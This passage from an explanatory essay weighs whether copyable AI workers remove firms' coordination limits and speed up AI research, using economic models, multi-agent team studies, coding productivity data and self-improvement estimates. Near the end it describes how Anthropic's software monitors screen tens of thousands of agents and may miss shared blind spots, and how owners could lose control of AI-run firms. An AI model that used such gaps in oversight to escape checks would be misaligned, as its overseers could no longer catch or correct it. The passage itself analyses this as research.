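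Another reply is that training a neural network already solves a coordination problem, because it adjusts every part of the network towards one objective. No chief executive can do that to employees' brains. This reply works well for a single model but is less convincing for a million copies that work on separate projects for months, which are much more like the departments of a firm. Dai's argument is a better reply to Hanson, because copies could share aims even if each was only as intelligent as a person.

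People might also insist on making some decisions themselves. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models a firm in which AI reduces the routine work of supervision but leaves some decisions to human managers. If those decisions take at least 2% of a manager's time for each subordinate, a manager can have at most 50 subordinates, however good the AI becomes. The number can grow without limit only if the decisions take no time.

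### Computers and shared mistakes

Every copy needs a computer to run on. Shulman expected owners to keep adding emulations as long as each earned more than its computing cost, which would lower wages and raise the price of computing until wages equaled the cost of computing. A firm can double its AI staff overnight only if it already has enough spare chips. After that, its growth depends on chip factories and power stations. Vinding made a similar argument about the economy as a whole.

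Identical workers also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of AI copies correlate at 0.9, averaging a million copies' estimates is only about as accurate as averaging 1.1 independent ones, compared with nearly five for a large group of people in the earlier example. The firm can train some copies differently, but then it loses part of the benefit of identical workers. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, nearly all the firms in some countries use the same management software, and researchers worry that one event could cause errors in all of those firms at once.

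Sharing knowledge too quickly might cause a similar problem. Patel's firm spreads every idea to all its workers instantly, which could remove the kind of disagreement that organizations in March's simulation learned from. But Patel also suggests that a firm might let its departments compete for money and computing power, which could preserve some variety.

### Amdahl's law

Much of a firm's work will not speed up just because its thinking does. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

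1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of laboratory tests. AI workers do the first part a hundred times faster, in 0.9 days, but the tests still take 10. The project now takes 10.9 days instead of 100, so it is about 9 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Gain if that share is 100 times faster | Gain if it takes no time at all |
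|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Another hundredfold improvement in the AI would save less than a day. The firm could build more laboratories and run a thousand projects at once, and with better thinking it might find that some tests are unnecessary. But if each project depends on the results of the one before, the firm can complete only one project every ten days.

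### Measuring success from outside

Even a firm that did nothing physical would have to find out whether its plans worked. Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that fast internal planning needs a slower outside test, such as profit or bankruptcy, to correct it. Without that test, a planner can keep getting better at reaching the wrong target. An automated firm might simulate a thousand strategies in five minutes, but if its model of the customers is wrong, the results will be wrong too. It may have to wait a year to see whether real customers renew their contracts.

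Patel accepts this and gives it as a reason why one giant firm might not take over the economy. He adds that better software could speed up the feedback and let firms grow much larger than they are now. For self-improvement, the outside test matters most where success is hard to measure. Checking whether a program runs faster can take seconds, but finding out whether a new way of managing research works might take years.

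The owners would also have trouble judging success. In Patel's firm, the AI managers know everything about the business while the shareholders know "roughly nothing". Copying may therefore solve the principal-agent problem among the workers but worsen it between the workers and the owners. Owners who couldn't follow what the firm was doing might refuse to let it expand, or might let it expand and lose control of it.

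Hanson was less worried about this. He estimated the harm of weak control from the extra pay and power that leaders of organizations already take for themselves, and thought people could tolerate two or four times as much from AI. But he assumed that each AI firm would be a small part of the world economy and that competition would limit the damage. If Dai is right about how large such firms could become, that assumption may be wrong.

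### Larger firms or cheaper markets?

Economists disagree about whether AI will make firms larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect that it will. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because people on the spot hold much of the useful knowledge. They think AI can turn more of this knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and help headquarters process it.

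Their model has N local managers and a headquarters that can process information from K of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by more than:

(N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here α is the share of that return a manager could get without headquarters. In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, coordination has to raise the return sixfold if headquarters can process information from 20 cafés, but by only about 20% if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because signals take time to travel, some situations are too rare for AI to learn from, and the law may require a human to decide.

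*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives another reason to expect larger firms. AI agents keep improving as they get more data, and a firm can give each improvement to all its agents at once, so its costs per unit may fall as it grows. That could help the largest firm in an industry pull ahead of the others.

But AI could also make it easier to buy from outside. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might very cheaply find prices, negotiate and check that the other side keeps its promises. According to Coase, people form firms because of the costs of these tasks. If AI halves the cost of every job that the furniture maker from the earlier example organizes itself, and also halves the cost of buying a job, the firm will still do seven jobs and buy the rest. Shahidi and colleagues add that cheap transactions can create new costs, for example when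 job applicants use AI to send so many applications that employers can't find the good ones.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) applies both effects to Williamson's theory. AI should reduce how much of the boss's intention is lost at each level of management and let each manager supervise more people, which favours large firms. But the paper predicts that cheaper markets will matter more, making firms smaller overall, with large differences between fields depending on how fast knowledge goes out of date.

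More capable workers don't necessarily make a larger firm worthwhile. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), human programmers are most productive in firms of six. Twelve programmers have a total output of 59.5 in two firms of six, but only 57.2 in one firm of twelve. Making them more competent raises output in firms of every size, but the best size is still six. Better coordination raises the best size, and the paper argues that AI agents need not face the same friction as people.

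These are all theoretical models, and their predictions depend on which cost AI reduces most. An intelligence explosion doesn't require one giant firm. If AI lowered the cost of trading enough, thousands of small firms that sold each other improvements could speed up together, and none would have to solve the coordination problem that Hanson describes.

### A faster rate or rising returns?

Shulman distinguished between using only fresh, alert copies, which works like a one-time multiplier of output, and producing better workers in each generation, which yields cumulative gains. In the growth law, a one-time multiplier raises the speed, k, but not the returns exponent, r.

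In Jones's model with the earlier values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 0.6 for a fixed staff. If a laboratory copies its 100 researchers until it has 10,000, research speeds up by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16, but r is still 0.6. Each doubling of ability comes much sooner than it would have, but still takes longer than the one before.

Even the factor of 16 may be too high. A speaker in Epoch AI's *economics of ai* points out that Jones's model has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Under the opposite kind of model, he says, research depends only on spending on equipment, so automating the researchers would change nothing. He thinks such models are too extreme and Jones's is closer to the truth.

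For r to rise, every improvement has to lead to more copies, as in the earlier example where AI researchers made their own software more efficient and r became 1.2. Human organizations can't expand their research staff this way because recruits take years to train and good ones are scarce. Copying is therefore a strong reason to expect a higher k, but it is a reason to expect an r above 1 only if the extra copies keep adding enough to the research.

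AI workers that can be copied might not remove these limits. If the copies have the same ideas so often that λ falls to 0.3, r is only 0.9. It is also 0.9 if experiments matter as much as researchers and the laboratory can't expand. In software research, more efficient programs may also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would push r back towards 1.2. This is much less likely in drug research, because patients take just as long to recover however many AI workers there are.

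## What do teams of AI agents and firms that use them show so far?

The values of λ and β in the last section were only illustrations. But companies already run AI models as agents, which are programs that plan, use tools and act on the results. Researchers have begun to measure how well these agents work together and how much they add to a firm's output.

### The same computing, split between agents

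In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to single agents and to small teams. They tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent.

They organized the teams in four ways. Independent agents worked separately, and a program simply joined their answers together. In centralized teams, one agent assigned the work and checked it. Decentralized teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct contact between members. The table shows average success rates, with the best and worst of the four kinds of team for each set of tasks:

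| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Typing commands to run a computer | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The financial questions were easy to split up. One agent could read the news while another read the company's official filings, and a coordinator combined what they found. Crafting an object takes only a few steps, and each depends on the one before. A single agent could find the recipe and check the materials almost at once, but teams gave these jobs to separate agents and then used much of their budget on messages. Human groups also gain most from jobs that are easy to split up.

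Averaged across all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, although decentralized teams still gained a little on the office tasks. If that threshold holds, teams will become less useful for today's tasks as models improve, and will be worth using mainly on harder ones.

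In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The effect on results was far smaller, with independent agents failing 63% of their tasks and single agents failing 53%. Checking seems to help, since centralized teams failed about as often as single agents.

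Teams also needed many more rounds of reasoning. A single agent took about 7 on average, a decentralized team 26 and a hybrid team 44. The number rose roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, nearly as fast as the number of possible links between members. At that rate, doubling a large team would more than triple the rounds. But Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to teams of no more than four, so it may not hold for larger ones.

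The fixed budget makes this a fair test of teamwork but a poor test of copying, because a laboratory that made a thousand copies of an AI worker would normally give them a thousand times as much computing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) let total computing grow with the team. When agents built applications, each agent used the least text, and so the least computing, in teams of about eight. Beyond that size, total computing rose faster than the number of agents. These figures cover only computing, though, and a larger team may still be worthwhile if it builds something better or finishes sooner.

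### How agent teams go wrong

Teams of AI agents often did little better than a single agent, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues tested seven popular systems for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from the design of the team, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% arose between agents, for example when they worked from conflicting assumptions or failed to pass on information. Most of the rest came from poor checking.

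All of these problems are familiar from human organizations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a comparison with such organizations, which can fail badly when their structure is flawed, even if their members are capable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that agent teams may fail this way more often than human teams. But a firm that finds a good structure for its agents can copy it exactly, whereas General Motors struggled for years to reproduce what worked at NUMMI.

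Discussion can also make a team worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents had several rounds to exchange answers. The agents' first mistakes caused fewer of the failures than their later attempts to correct each other and reach agreement. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Some teams agreed too early, and some talked a member out of a correct answer that the others didn't share. March's simulated organizations lost knowledge in much the same way when their members learned too quickly from the official beliefs. Because the study is based on failed runs, it can't show how often discussion corrects a team that would otherwise have been wrong.

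### Twice as many code changes

Experiments on short tasks leave out most of what a firm does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use, so the tools had an unusually good chance of succeeding there.

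It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to that of coworkers in the same month. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools, then kept rising with use. So people had to learn by doing, even though the software arrived already trained. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

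At this company, as at many others, another developer normally reads a change before it becomes part of the product. The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by using software to check software:

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
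| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But this doesn't rule out defects that take longer to appear, or code that becomes harder to maintain because fewer people have read it.

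The value of the extra code is less clear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take about twice as much coding as before. Before a product is released, somebody has to review and test the new code, fit it to the rest and decide whether customers need it. The study by He and colleagues shows a queue forming at the review step.

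More automated review might shorten the queue, but AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Overlap, meaning the same criticism of the same part of a paper, was 20.9% between AI reviewers and 3.4% between human reviewers. The AI reviewers were still useful, because about 82% of the points that only they raised were correct. But three of them together matched human reviewers on only about half of the specific criticisms. This is direct evidence that adding AI workers brings in fewer new ideas than adding people does, though code may be different because programs can often be tested automatically.

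### Inside an AI laboratory

AI laboratories use their own models more heavily than almost any other firm, but most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. It didn't work entirely without people in any area Anthropic measured.

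Anthropic based these shares on Slack messages and other internal records, and it notes that its own models made the ratings. The share of work Claude does also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In one of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

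Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, or about six for each employee. A firm of 5,300 people growing at 40% a year, the rate in the earlier example of the Penrose effect, would need more than five years to add 30,000 more. The comparison exaggerates the amount of labour involved, since an agent may spend only minutes on a small task. Still, copying agents clearly lets a firm with enough chips add workers faster than it could if it had to train each one.

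Nobody could watch so many agents directly. According to Mint, software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Anthropic has avoided much of the work of supervision, but only by relying on software to choose which cases its staff see. If the monitors miss the same problems that the agents miss, staff may never hear about them.

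We know much less about the other limits that copying might remove. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents at once, with no more than one coordinator, so their results don't show how much of an instruction would survive five or ten levels of AI managers. None of these studies tested whether copies that have spent months on different jobs can pool what they have learned. They also didn't follow any AI-run firm long enough to see whether it got better at improving itself, as Engelbart wanted his laboratory to do.

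### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI's help with research could make AI progress speed up without any growth in human labour or in the computing used to train models. They start from Jones's model of research and multiply three numbers:

1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing a laboratory needs to train a model of a given ability. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1.
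2. **The effect of better models on research effort.** This is the hardest to measure.
3. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. Past models suggest a value of 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

If the product is above 1, r in the growth law is also above 1, and progress accelerates by itself. With these values, 4.5 extra points have to at least double research effort, which is about 15% per point, continuously compounded.

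They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to roughly 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, so each round of improvement is weaker than the one before.

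Even 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain. In early 2026, METR, which tests AI models and employs Cunningham, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point. Research also needs experiments, so making researchers twice as productive doesn't double research effort.

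But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. A fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not.

The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each extra point to keep growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding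 had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies reported their own figures, and OpenAI's measures how much it uses AI, which may rise faster than the benefit.

If the product passes 1, it may not stay above 1. AI might quickly improve the parts of model training where a computer can check the result, then run out of easy gains. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down until AI learned to improve the other parts. The calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which laboratories can spend on chips and data. This second feedback loop could keep progress fast for longer, though it works more slowly because somebody has to build the chips first.
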